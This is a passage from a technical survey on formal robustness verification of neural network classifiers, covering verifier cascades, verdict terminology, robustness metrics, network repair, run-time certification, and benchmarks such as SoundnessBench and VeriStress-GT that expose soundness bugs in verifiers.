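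The networks in this study receive histograms computed from sensor readings, and no tool could work out every histogram that noisy readings might produce. Longuet and colleagues therefore perturbed each series 10 times and used the lowest and highest value in each bin as the limits of the perturbation set. A proof from Marabou is exact for this box of histograms, but it doesn't guarantee stability under the sensor noise itself, because some noisy readings may produce a histogram outside the limits. A counterexample in the box may also never occur in orbit, since some histograms inside the limits may not correspond to any possible reading.

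### Reducing the cost

A test set can contain thousands of inputs, and a single hard query can take hours. One way to save time is the cascade of Maleki and Adibi, which runs verifiers from fastest to slowest and stops as soon as one certifies the input. Stopping there is safe because a proof from any sound verifier is enough. The cascade certifies every input that at least one of its verifiers can certify, so it certifies at least as many as the best of them alone.

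A cascade of a fast linear relaxation followed by semidefinite programming (SDP) was tested on two MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. The first network was trained with an SDP-based method, and the second was trained with a method based on linear relaxation.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Certified by linear relaxation alone | 42% | 82% |
| Certified by SDP alone | 88% | 88% |
| Certified by the cascade | 88% | 88% |
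| Running time saved, compared with SDP alone | 42% | 82% |
| Time saved when SDP constraints are added in stages | 59.2% | 87.3% |
| Time saved when stages of little benefit are also skipped | 66.2% | 89.5% |

The basic cascade reduces computation by exactly the share of inputs that the linear relaxation certifies, because those inputs never reach SDP and Maleki and Adibi leave the linear relaxation's much smaller computation out of the comparison. The saving from a cascade therefore depends on how many inputs its faster verifier certifies, which depends heavily on how the network was trained. The staged versions reduce computation further by trying SDP with fewer constraints first, and they still certify 88% of inputs.

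A cascade can also certify more inputs than any single verifier in it. In another of their examples, SDP alone certified 22% of the inputs, while the cascade certified 36% in less than half the time. SDP is the tighter method and should in principle have certified everything that the looser one did, but its solver often failed to converge. A cascade helps little with unstable inputs, because no verifier can certify them and they pass through every stage unless an attack has removed them beforehand. PGD found counterexamples for 10% of the inputs on the first network and 12% on the second.

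Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen verify several inputs together with BaVerLy, a tool built on MIPVerify. Images with the same label often cause similar calculations inside a network, so BaVerLy runs each image through the network, records which ReLUs are active, and groups images whose activation patterns differ in the fewest ReLUs. It passes a group's perturbation sets through the early layers separately, then through the remaining layers together as one mixed-integer program.

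If the program has no solution, BaVerLy has proved every image in the group stable together. If there is a solution, that solution identifies one image as suspect. It may be an artefact, since the joint program uses only bounds for the early layers. BaVerLy therefore checks the suspect image by itself through the whole network and continues with the rest of the group. Both checks reuse the bounds already computed. The tool also adjusts its group size as it runs, favouring sizes that have proved the most images per unit of time.

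The joint calculation has to start inside the network. Even the two closest images in the MNIST test set differ by 0.33 in at least one pixel, several times a typical ε, so a single box around a group of images contains many inputs that belong to no perturbation set. A variant of BaVerLy that used such boxes proved at most two of 100 images stable in 10 hours, while BaVerLy itself settled all the correctly classified images in the same set in 1.36 hours.

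BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as running MIPVerify on one image at a time, over 20 sets of 100 images, each set containing a single class. The largest gain was for images of the digit 1 on a network with five hidden layers, where the time fell from about 24 hours to 6. On the first 100 test images, with all classes mixed, the gains were smaller, between 1.4 and 2.6 times. Both tools are complete, so BaVerLy is faster without leaving inputs undecided. On one of the MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, BaVerLy found that 69 of the 88 correctly classified images were robust, while DeepZ, an incomplete method, could prove only 56 of them robust.

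### What the tools report

Different tools use different words for the same verdict, and sometimes the same word for different verdicts.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, one query per other label | all queries unsatisfiable | any query satisfiable | inconclusive |
| α,β-CROWN, in the competition's format | unsat | sat | unknown or timeout |
| MathWorks | verified | violated | unproven |
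| BaVerLy | Robust | Non-Robust | does not arise |
| Cascade of Maleki and Adibi | robust | no separate word | non-robust |

A "non-robust" result from BaVerLy means that the property definitely fails, whereas in the cascade it means only that no verifier found a proof, so the input may still be stable. Treating the cascade's result as a refutation would make weaknesses of the bounds look like weaknesses of the network.

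An example in MathWorks' documentation shows how large the error from counting unproven inputs as failures could be. The function checks 500 images of digits with the default CROWN bounds and returns 38 verified, none violated and 462 unproven. The code sets the perturbation to 0.1, although the accompanying text gives 0.01. Counting the unproven images as failures would mean reporting over 92% of the images as unstable without a single counterexample. With α-CROWN and a perturbation of 0.01, the function returns 493 verified, 2 violated and 5 unproven for the same network. The two runs differ in both ε and method, so they don't show how much each contributed to the change.

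The MathWorks function has a fourth value, "<undefined>", which appears when it reports a separate result for each label. It marks the entry for the reference label, since an image of a 7 cannot be misclassified as a 7. The value does not mean "undecided" and does not affect the input's category.

The meaning of a verdict also depends on the reference label. MathWorks' function takes this label as an argument, and the examples supply the true label. "Verified" then means robust, because the network must give the true label everywhere in the set, including at the original image. "Violated" is ambiguous, because the network may have misclassified the image before any perturbation. In an example with a different network, 13 of 20 images are violated, and the count doesn't show which of them were already misclassified. Comparing the labels first, as in step 1, would separate the fragile images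 from the rest. Splitting the rest into vulnerable and broken would take a second query with the network's own label.

BaVerLy checks whether the network assigns each image to the class that the user names. If it doesn't, the tool marks the image as Non-Robust before any verification starts. The output uses this same label for fragile, vulnerable and broken images. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also report how many images were correctly classified, which lets a reader count the fragile images separately. In the example with ε = 0.1, 69 of the 100 images were robust, 19 were fragile, and 12 were either vulnerable or broken. To divide those 12, a user could run BaVerLy again with each image listed under the class that the network gives it.

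## How fragility differs from misclassification

A misclassification is a wrong output at a single input, and anyone who has the true label can detect it by running the network once. A network is fragile at a test input if it classifies that input correctly but classifies some other point in the surrounding perturbation set differently. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that robust accuracy, which it calls "astuteness", therefore can't be measured directly, as ordinary accuracy can, without a way to certify how far from each input the prediction holds.

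Test accuracy depends only on the unperturbed inputs, so every fragile input counts as correct. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 94.38% of the test images correctly. When an attack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, accuracy fell to 0.00%, so practically every correct answer was fragile.

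### What each query can separate

When the property is checked against the true label, a misclassified input is itself a counterexample, even without any perturbation. The verifier therefore returns "violated" for fragile, vulnerable and broken inputs alike.

If the reference label is the one the network predicted, the property can fail only when the predicted label changes. The verifier therefore returns "proved" for a vulnerable input, even though the network misclassifies it.

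| Category | Answer at the input | True-label query | Predicted-label query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | correct | proved | proved |
| Fragile | correct | violated | violated |
| Vulnerable | incorrect | violated | proved |
| Broken | incorrect | violated | violated |

The true-label query separates robust inputs from all others, and the predicted-label query separates stable inputs from unstable ones. Running both doesn't distinguish fragile inputs from broken ones, because both kinds fail both queries. The counterexample doesn't distinguish them either, since a verifier may return any point where the property fails, and a perturbed point with a wrong label can occur near a fragile input as easily as near a broken one.

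Only the network's answer at the unperturbed input distinguishes these two categories, so a tester using either query must also run the network once on that input (a forward pass). The forward pass and the predicted-label query together identify all four categories, but the true-label query can't separate the two kinds of misclassified input. A tester who only wants to count robust and fragile inputs can skip the verifier on every misclassified input.

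Some papers use both the predicted label and the correct label as references. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) state the robustness query against the predicted label but define the critical radius as the largest perturbation for which the answer provably stays correct. The two labels are the same for correctly classified inputs, which are the ones they analysed for 12 MNIST networks. For a misclassified input, no perturbation size, including zero, satisfies their definition of the critical radius. A vulnerable input can nevertheless have a large radius when measured against the predicted label. The average radius over a whole test set therefore depends on whether misclassified inputs are left out, counted as zero or measured against the predicted label.

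### Summary figures for one set of 100 inputs

Take an invented test set with 63 robust, 27 fragile, 4 vulnerable and 6 broken inputs. The figures in common use come out as follows:

| Figure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (63 + 27) / 100 | 90% |
| Robust accuracy, all inputs | 63 / 100 | 63% |
| Robust accuracy, correct inputs only | 63 / 90 | 70% |
| Natural error | (4 + 6) / 100 | 10% |
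| Boundary error | 27 / 100 | 27% |
| Robust error | (10 + 27) / 100 | 37% |
| Stability | (63 + 4) / 100 | 67% |
| Stability risk | (27 + 6) / 100 | 33% |

Bosman and colleagues define robust accuracy over all inputs but note that some studies leave out the inputs that the network misclassified to begin with. This choice can reverse a comparison between networks. Suppose that, out of 100 inputs, one network has 63 robust, 27 fragile and 10 misclassified, while another has 56 robust, 14 fragile and 30 misclassified. The first network has higher robust accuracy over all inputs (63% against 56%), but the second has higher robust accuracy over correctly classified inputs (80% against 70%). Multiplying the figure for correctly classified inputs by the network's accuracy gives the figure for all inputs, so a paper that reports robust accuracy over correctly classified inputs should also report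 accuracy.

The split into natural and boundary error comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They work with two classes. The true label Y is +1 or −1, and the sign of the score f(X) gives the prediction, so the product f(X)Y is positive when the network is right. With X′ standing for a point in the perturbation set of X, the three errors are the probabilities of these events:

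natural error: f(X)Y ≤ 0

boundary error: f(X)Y > 0, and f(X)f(X′) ≤ 0 for some X′

robust error: f(X′)Y ≤ 0 for some X′

Robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error. If some point in the set gets the wrong label, either X itself is misclassified, or X is classified correctly and another point is not. Boundary error covers the second case, so it is the same quantity as the fragility ratio. Despite its name, it excludes broken inputs, which are also near the decision boundary but count toward natural error. In the invented set, 33 inputs are close enough to the boundary for their label to change, but only 27 contribute to boundary error. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) states the condition that X is classified correctly, describing the boundary error as the probability of points "correctly classified but near the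 boundary".

Tao and colleagues further split boundary error into accuracy times the failure rate among correctly classified inputs. Here that is 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27, where the 30% failure rate is 100% minus the restricted robust accuracy of 70%.

Robust error alone doesn't show whether a network is mostly wrong or mostly fragile. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with inputs on a line from 0 to 1, divided into stripes of width ε whose true labels alternate. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly makes no natural errors, but every point is within ε of a neighbouring stripe, so all its inputs are fragile and its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 has a natural error of 50%, a boundary error of zero and a robust error of 50%, with half its inputs robust and half vulnerable. The example is deliberately harsh, since the true class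 changes inside every perturbation set.

Stability risk changes when a broken input becomes vulnerable, but robust error doesn't. Tao and colleagues define stability risk as the share of inputs, whether classified correctly or not, whose predicted label changes somewhere in the perturbation set. PGD-AT, a common training method, targets robust error by training a network to give the true label on the worst perturbed inputs it can find. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues derived from their split, combines an ordinary accuracy term with a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs before and after perturbation. That penalty also applies to misclassified inputs, so TRADES rewards a network for making wrong answers stable.

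### Four definitions that detect different failures

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compare four properties that researchers have called robustness. Each must hold at every point x within ε of the test input x̂:

- Classification robustness: the true label has the highest score at x.
- Strong classification robustness: the true label's score at x is above a threshold η.
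- Standard robustness: the network's output at x differs from its output at x̂ by at most δ.
- Lipschitz robustness: the difference between the two outputs is at most L times the distance between x and x̂.

| Definition | Uses the true label | Inputs on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | yes | all fragile, vulnerable and broken inputs |
| Strong classification, η above 0.5 | yes | the same, plus robust inputs with low scores |
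| Standard | no | can fail in any category |
| Lipschitz | no | can fail in any category |

Classification robustness is the true-label query, so it holds exactly for robust inputs. The strong version requires the true label to score at least η throughout the set, and it assumes that the scores are probabilities that add up to 1. A label that scores above 0.5 must then have the highest score, so an input that passes with η above 0.5 is robust. But a robust input can fail. If a picture of a 7 gets 0.45 for 7 and at most 0.3 for any other digit throughout the set, it is robust but fails at η = 0.52, the value used in the work that introduced this definition. Lowering η to 0.4 would allow some misclassified inputs to pass, because a true label with 0.42 meets the threshold even when another label has 0.5.

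Standard robustness limits how much the output changes, whether or not the label changes. Casadio and colleagues give the example of an ambiguous digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51% probability. If a perturbation lowers this to 49%, the label flips to 9 but the output barely moves, so a fragile input can satisfy standard robustness. If the perturbation raises it to 91%, the label stays the same but the output moves a long way, so an input in the robust category can violate standard robustness.

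The conflict largely disappears on confident predictions. If no score changes by more than δ, the margin between the top score and any rival falls by at most 2δ, so the label can't change if the original margin is larger than 2δ. A 7 scored at 85% leads every rival by at least 70 percentage points and keeps its label for any δ below 35 points. If the 51% digit has a rival at 49%, δ must be below one point. Even when δ is small enough to keep the label, standard robustness proves only stability, so a vulnerable input can satisfy it as well as a robust one.

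The definitions gave very different results when Casadio and colleagues ran Marabou on 200 test images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with ε = 0.1. On a network trained for Lipschitz robustness, standard robustness held for 100% of the images and classification robustness for 34%. The outputs were scores between −100 and 100, and δ was 10, so two labels whose scores were less than 20 points apart could swap order without violating standard robustness. Lipschitz robustness held for none of the images on any network tested.

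Casadio and colleagues nevertheless recommend avoiding both classification-based definitions where possible. One of their reasons concerns training, which minimises an ordinary loss with weight α plus a robustness penalty with weight β. If the penalty refers to the true label, it also penalises vulnerable inputs, where the network is stable but wrong. Both terms then reward accuracy, so the weights no longer control the balance between accuracy and robustness. This is a good argument about training, but it doesn't carry over to reporting results, because only classification robustness gives robust accuracy directly, and Casadio and colleagues rate it the easiest of the four definitions to interpret.

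### Broken inputs and the right answer

With two labels, every broken input has a perturbation that the classifier labels correctly, but with three labels this may not hold. Suppose a classifier on a line answers A below 1, B from 1 up to 2, and C from 2 upwards. If ε is 0.5 and the true label is A, the inputs 1.3 and 1.8 are both broken. Perturbations of 1.3 range from 0.8 to 1.8, where the classifier answers A or B, so a small change can correct the error. Perturbations of 1.8 range from 1.3 to 2.3, where the classifier answers only B or C, so no perturbation within ε corrects the error.

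Tao and colleagues use the term "hypocritical example" for a misclassified input that has been altered slightly so that the network labels it correctly. They worry that someone who supplies test images could alter them this way so that a bad network passes its evaluation. A network they trained on data with 90% noisy labels had an accuracy of 9.8% on clean images and 100.0% on images altered this way. In the invented set of 100, if five of the six broken inputs can reach the right label, such a supplier could raise the measured accuracy from 90% to 95%. The vulnerable inputs would still count as errors, which is why Tao and colleagues regard stability as desirable even where the network is wrong.

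After PGD-AT training, the attack corrected about 81% of the errors on CIFAR-10, 63% on the 100-class CIFAR-100 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. This suggests that a misclassified input is often close to one the network labels correctly. The attack succeeded much less often when its target was a label chosen without regard to the correct one. The corrected errors are all broken, but the rest aren't necessarily vulnerable, because the attack may have missed a correction and some errors may change only to another wrong label.

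### Repairing a point or a region

Repairing a misclassification has a definite goal, which is to make the network return the true label at that input. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes pointwise repair, which constrains the output at finitely many points, from polytope repair, which constrains it throughout flat-sided regions that can contain infinitely many points. Pointwise repair can correct a vulnerable or broken input but may leave it fragile, because it does not constrain the output at neighbouring points.

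A fragile input already satisfies the pointwise requirement. Adding the verifier's counterexample to the list of points corrects that one failure but may leave others in the perturbation set. Making the input robust requires repairing the network over the whole set.

Polytope repair reduces the problem of repairing a region to repairing its corners. A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of the input space, and a linear function maps a polytope into a target polytope exactly when it maps every corner there. The method cuts the region along the borders of these pieces and applies pointwise repair to the resulting corners, changing only parameters that don't move the borders. This is practical for a network with two inputs, but the perturbation set of an MNIST image is a box with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners even before it is cut.

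According to *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), this approach doesn't scale beyond two-dimensional regions. The paper's own method, REASSURE, can repair the entire linear piece around a faulty point, even in the 784 dimensions of MNIST. A linear piece and a perturbation set are different regions, though, so a verifier still has to check whether the repaired input is robust.

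Repairing a network can also make correct outputs incorrect. In an experiment on a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance network, the REASSURE paper measures the share of correct linear pieces that became incorrect after each repair. Rerunning the test set would be a weaker check, because a repair that turns robust inputs into fragile ones does not change their predicted labels, so accuracy stays the same.

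### Stability checks at run time

True labels are available for a test set but not for the inputs a deployed network receives. A stability check needs only the network's own answer, so a system can run it on each input and decline to answer when the check fails. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) calls this online certification, as opposed to offline certification on a test set. With a verifier that settles every query, the system would accept the robust and vulnerable inputs and reject the fragile and broken ones. On the invented set, it would accept 67 inputs, 63 of them correctly classified, so accuracy would rise from 90% on all inputs to 94% on accepted ones. It would also reject 33 inputs, 27 of which the network had classified correctly.

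A successful adversarial example of size ε or less always fails such a check, because its label is wrong and the correctly classified original is within ε of it, which makes it broken. A certificate therefore guarantees that manipulation of up to ε has not changed the label, since the original would be in the perturbation set of the altered input and get the same label. The availability paper goes too far when it treats a certificate as a guarantee that nobody has manipulated the input. A certified label can also be wrong. A run-time check would never reject an answer from the classifier that labels every picture 7, or from the one in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) that always answers "dog".

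A certification check is practical only if it is fast. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) describes networks with an extra "reject" output, which they return whenever they can't certify the required property. They certify it using a limit on how fast the scores can change with the input, which takes little more computation than a forward pass.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, used a general verifier instead. On a network of about 100 neurons, each complete check took 11 seconds on average, while an incomplete check took less than one second. They measured the radius around each input within which the predicted label provably holds, whether or not that label is correct, and found that it was usually much larger for correctly classified inputs. In one small MNIST network, the radius averaged 0.0227 for correctly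 classified inputs and 0.0056 for misclassified ones. The difference was smaller in a CIFAR-10 network with 73.66% accuracy, where the averages were 0.0017 and 0.0009.

They then rejected every input whose radius fell below a threshold. On an MNIST network with 98.62% accuracy, a threshold of 0.01 rejected 75% of the misclassified test images and 3% of the correctly classified ones. Applied to all 10,000 MNIST test images, these rates would reject about 104 misclassified images and 296 correctly classified ones, because the network makes so few errors. Accuracy on the remaining images would be about 99.6%. These estimates are rough because each rate comes from 100 images.

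Rejected images are not necessarily fragile or broken, because the incomplete verifier may have failed to prove a property that holds. Misclassified images that pass are vulnerable at 0.01, because the verifier has proved their predicted labels stable at that size. A more precise verifier would accept them too. Raising the threshold to 0.016 rejected all 100 misclassified images in the sample, along with 24 of the 100 correctly classified ones.

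## Undecided inputs and mistaken verdicts

An input with an undecided verdict is still either robust or fragile if the network classified it correctly, and either vulnerable or broken if it didn't. This sets a lower and an upper limit on the share of inputs in each category.

### Limits on each share

Suppose that a verifier returns these verdicts on 100 test inputs:

| | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Total |
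|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 60 | 22 | 8 | 90 |
| **Incorrect** | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The verifier has proved 60 correct inputs stable, so at least 60% of the test set is robust. If the eight undecided correct inputs are stable too, the share is 68%. The other limits follow in the same way:

| Share | Lower limit | Upper limit | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | correct and proved | correct and not refuted | 60% to 68% |
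| Fragile | correct and refuted | correct and not proved | 22% to 30% |
| Vulnerable | incorrect and proved | incorrect and not refuted | 3% to 5% |
| Broken | incorrect and refuted | incorrect and not proved | 5% to 7% |

The upper limits can't all hold at once, because robustness and fragility add up to the accuracy, which is 90%. If 68% of the inputs are robust, 22% are fragile. Stability has a wider range, from 63% to 73%, because any of the ten undecided inputs might be stable.

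Ranzato and Zanella report ranges of this kind for their tree-ensemble verifier, silva. They allowed it one second per image on the 10,000 MNIST test images. For a forest of 50 trees with a maximum depth of 25, they give an accuracy of 96.5%, with 43.0 ± 1.5% of the images robust and 53.5 ± 1.5% fragile. Robustness therefore lies between 41.5% and 44.5%, and fragility between 52.0% and 55.0%. The approximate counts behind these figures are:

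| | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 4,150 | 5,200 | 300 |
| **Incorrect** | 10 | 340 | 0 |

The vulnerable share of 0.1% and the broken share of 3.4% have no range so, allowing for rounding, the forest classified every undecided image correctly.

If silva's verdicts are right, the ± 1.5 means that the robust share of these 10,000 images must lie between 41.5% and 44.5%, with no reason to think 43.0% is more likely than either end. It is not a statistical margin of error, and it does not include the uncertainty that comes from testing on one sample of images rather than another.

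The whole run took 874 seconds. If each undecided image used its full one-second limit, 3% of the images took about a third of the running time. A longer limit can narrow the range, but the remaining images are those on which silva is slowest.

### Comparing models

How undecided inputs are counted in a single robustness figure can change which model looks better. The two hypothetical networks below each classify 90 of 100 inputs correctly, and the verifier reaches a verdict on all the misclassified inputs.

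| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and proved | 60 | 55 |
| Correct and refuted | 25 | 15 |
| Correct and undecided | 5 | 20 |
| Robust share if undecided inputs count as fragile | 60% | 55% |
| Robust share if undecided inputs count as robust | 65% | 75% |
| Robust share if undecided inputs are left out | 63% | 69% |

Counting undecided inputs as fragile penalises a network for being hard to verify. Semidefinite programming certified the same share of inputs on both of Maleki and Adibi's MNIST networks, but a researcher who had only linear relaxation and counted every uncertified input as unstable would conclude that the second network was about twice as robust as the first.

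Counting undecided inputs as robust has the opposite bias. It raises the score of a network whose counterexamples are hard to find, and a network too large for the verifier to settle any query would get a perfect score on the inputs it classifies correctly.

Leaving out undecided inputs assumes that they resemble the others, and they usually don't. Troxell and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on small networks whose scores are polynomials, placing each input so that a known point of the decision boundary lay just outside its perturbation set. When the gap was 0.005, the verifier proved all five inputs stable within its 300-second limit. With a gap of 0.001 it proved four, and with 0.0001 only one. Inputs tested just below their critical radius are therefore more likely to end up undecided than inputs far from the boundary.

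Comparing the ranges is safer. If two ranges don't overlap, the order is certain for that test set, however the undecided inputs turn out. Network A is between 60% and 65% robust and network B between 55% and 75%, so these verdicts don't show which is more robust. The same is true of two of silva's forests with 50 trees. Robustness is between 41.5% and 44.5% with a maximum depth of 25, and between 39.8% and 42.6% with a maximum depth of 50. The shallower forest's midpoint is 1.8 points higher, but the ranges overlap, so the deeper one could still be more robust.

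### How a verdict can be wrong

All these limits assume that every proof and every counterexample is genuine. A false proof makes a fragile input look robust or a broken input look vulnerable. A false counterexample does the reverse. Neither error changes the measured accuracy, so a total that adds up correctly is no evidence that the verdicts are right.

One source of error is floating-point rounding. Verifiers are sound on paper because the mathematics uses exact real numbers, but most of them calculate with numbers of about 16 significant digits. Suppose that a margin is

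10¹⁶ − (10¹⁶ + 1) + 0.5.

The margin's exact value is −0.5, so another label wins. In standard double precision, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so the calculation gives +0.5 and the verifier reports a proof. Real networks rarely contain numbers this large, but smaller rounding errors can have the same effect when a margin is very close to zero.

An optimisation solver normally accepts a constraint as satisfied if the violation is below a small threshold, called the tolerance, because rounding would otherwise make it reject valid solutions. The earlier two-input network has a smallest margin of 1 − 2ε, so its critical radius is 0.5. At ε = 0.4999996 the smallest margin is 0.0000008, so the input is stable, but a solver with a tolerance of one millionth could accept that margin as zero and report a counterexample.

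The third source is ordinary programming mistakes. A verifier contains separate code for each type of layer, each splitting rule and each solver it calls, and an error in any of this code can invalidate a proof even when the underlying theory is sound.

### Disagreements at VNN-COMP

The annual competition requires its tools to provide counterexamples, but these don't settle every disagreement. According to Troxell and colleagues, who cite the 2025 competition report, the organisers take a majority vote when tools disagree because of numerical tolerances. If no tool finds a valid counterexample, and the tools either claim a proof or time out, the organisers treat the input as robust.

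The competition's scoring discourages guessing. An answer with probability p of being right earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 93.75%. But a team loses 150 points for a false proof only if somebody discovers the error, which usually requires another tool to find a counterexample.

This safeguard failed in 2023 on a set of queries that the α,β-CROWN team had proposed for vision transformers, a type of image network. No participant could refute any of the queries, and the rival tool Marabou reported 100% of them as proved. *SoundnessBench* recounts that these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in the way Marabou used an external solver.

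Voting can also fail because tools that share code can share mistakes. For example, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library. An error in that library could lead both tools to the same wrong verdict, which would then be counted as two votes.

### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

A test with known answers avoids this dependence on other tools. *SoundnessBench* trained networks to misclassify particular points and then gave verifiers the inputs around those points, so any claimed proof of robustness on those inputs is false.

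Each of their small, artificial inputs consists of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1, with a random label of 0 or 1. To plant a counterexample, they moved every number up or down by 98% to 100% of ε, which was 0.2 or 0.5, and gave the resulting point the other label. The planted point therefore lies close to a corner of the perturbation set.

Training had two conflicting aims. The network had to misclassify the planted point, but it also had to resist attacks everywhere else in the set, or a verifier's opening attack would find a counterexample and no attempt at a proof would follow. Two techniques made this possible:

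- The training loss asked for only a small lead for the wrong label, 0.01, because a large lead makes the surrounding area easier for an attack to find. In one setting, this raised the average number of hidden counterexamples from 1.2 to 10 out of 10.
- At each step, the network trained on attacks from the last 300 rounds as well as the newest one. With only the newest attack, none of the planted points stayed hidden.

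The developers then attacked every input with projected gradient descent, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The attacks found no counterexample for 206 of the 260 inputs with planted counterexamples. On the two networks the developers examined more closely, the planted points lay on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest point with the correct label, so the misclassified regions are very thin. The networks classify all 206 inputs correctly when unperturbed, so all 206 are fragile. The test also includes 260 ordinary inputs without planted points, so that a tool's developers can't assume that every query has a counterexample.

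The 26 networks include fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. With a limit of 100 seconds per query, the developers tested four verifiers in seven configurations:

| Configuration | Queries on supported networks | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on activations | 206 | 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input ranges | 206 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on activations | 206 | 10 |
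| NeuralSAT, splitting the input ranges | 206 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 |

All the false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values by its average. Both verifiers use the library auto_LiRPA, which returned wrong bounds, without warning, whenever the window moved by anything other than its own width. The library's developers used the test cases to fix the error, and both verifiers now include the fix.

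The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs on 19 of the 20 vision-transformer inputs and on 10 inputs to a network with tanh activations. Marabou's developers suspect its interaction with part of the commercial solver Gurobi, but nobody has identified the exact cause.

A score of zero is weaker evidence of soundness than it seems. PyRAT neither proved nor refuted any of the 186 planted inputs it could process, and a tool that returns no verdicts can't give a false proof. The test's developers also put deliberate errors into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to check whether the test would reveal them. On four convolutional networks, neither tool gave a false proof until the developers discarded at least 38% of the new cases at each splitting step. They present this as a sign that the test works, but it also means a verifier could skip a third of the new cases at each step on those networks and still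 pass.

### Testing verifiers with inputs known to be robust

Troxell and colleagues approach the problem from the other side with VeriStress-GT, a program that builds networks and inputs whose stability follows from the construction. Such inputs can reveal false counterexamples, and they show how often a verifier fails to prove something true. The 2026 study used 225 of them:

| Construction | Inputs | Why the label can't change |
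|---|---|---|
| Exact radius | 31 | ε is below the critical radius, computed by a mixed-integer program |
| Paired ReLUs | 14 | at least one ReLU in each pair is always active |
| Input corners | 22 | the margin is smallest at a corner of the set, and is positive there |
| Constant on the set | 5 | the first layers map the whole set to one point |
| Contractive convolutional network | 50 | successive layers shrink the effect of a perturbation |
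| Paired convolutional channels | 46 | the true label's score adds only terms that can't be negative |
| Attention layers | 35 | the scores can't change enough to close the margin |
| Polynomial network | 22 | a numerical search finds no decision boundary in the set |

The paired ReLUs show how a proof that is easy for a person can be hard for a verifier. Let t vary between −1 and 1 over the perturbation set, and let two ReLUs receive 0.1 + t and 0.1 − t. Each can output zero, since its input can fall to −0.9. But the inputs add up to 0.2, so the larger is always at least 0.1. If the true label's score is the larger of the two outputs and every other label scores zero, the margin is always at least 0.1. A verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately can't rule out both outputs being zero, so it needs further work to prove a positive margin. Troxell and colleagues make the problem harder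 by using up to 128 pairs.

The label "known to be robust" is less certain for the 22 inputs to the polynomial networks. Troxell and colleagues describe all their labels as analytic proofs, but here they searched for a decision boundary with an optimiser started from 50 random points, and kept the input if they found none. This search can miss a boundary, just as an attack can miss a counterexample. The exact-radius labels also depend on the precision of the solver that computed the radius, which matters when ε is as high as 99.999% of that radius.

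Five verifiers had 600 seconds per query:

| Verifier | Proved | False counterexample | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false counterexamples to numerical tolerances. Setting ε to 0.999 times the exact critical radius was enough to produce them in several tools.

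The tools failed to answer far more often than they answered wrongly. Someone who counted every unproved input as fragile would conclude that 86% of these inputs were robust using α,β-CROWN and 45% using nnenum, although the intended answer is 100%. The most effective tool depended on the construction. PyRAT proved all 14 paired-ReLU inputs robust, while Marabou proved two and nnenum none. On the exact-radius inputs, NeuralSAT proved 27 of 31 robust and PyRAT 19.

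If every test input is robust, no proof of robustness can be false, so Troxell and colleagues also built inputs with ε above the exact radius, where a counterexample must exist. These exposed a bug in an open-source verifier that the paper doesn't name. To prove that a picture of a 7 is robust, a verifier must rule out each of the other nine digits. The faulty routine checked them in turn but returned only the result for the last. If some perturbation changed the 7 to a 2 and none changed it to the last digit checked, the verifier could report a false proof. The developers accepted a correction that reports a proof only after the verifier has ruled out all nine alternatives.

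The error can occur only when there are at least two alternatives to the correct label. Every network in *SoundnessBench* has only two labels, so its queries have a single alternative and could not have triggered the error. A verifier that passes one test may still contain errors that only another test would reveal.

### A certifier with a proof of its own code

Testing a certifier can expose bugs but can't show that none remain, which is also why people verify networks. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) therefore verify the certifier itself in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check mathematically that code meets a stated specification. Their specification is that the program certifies an output only if no input within ε of the original would change the label.

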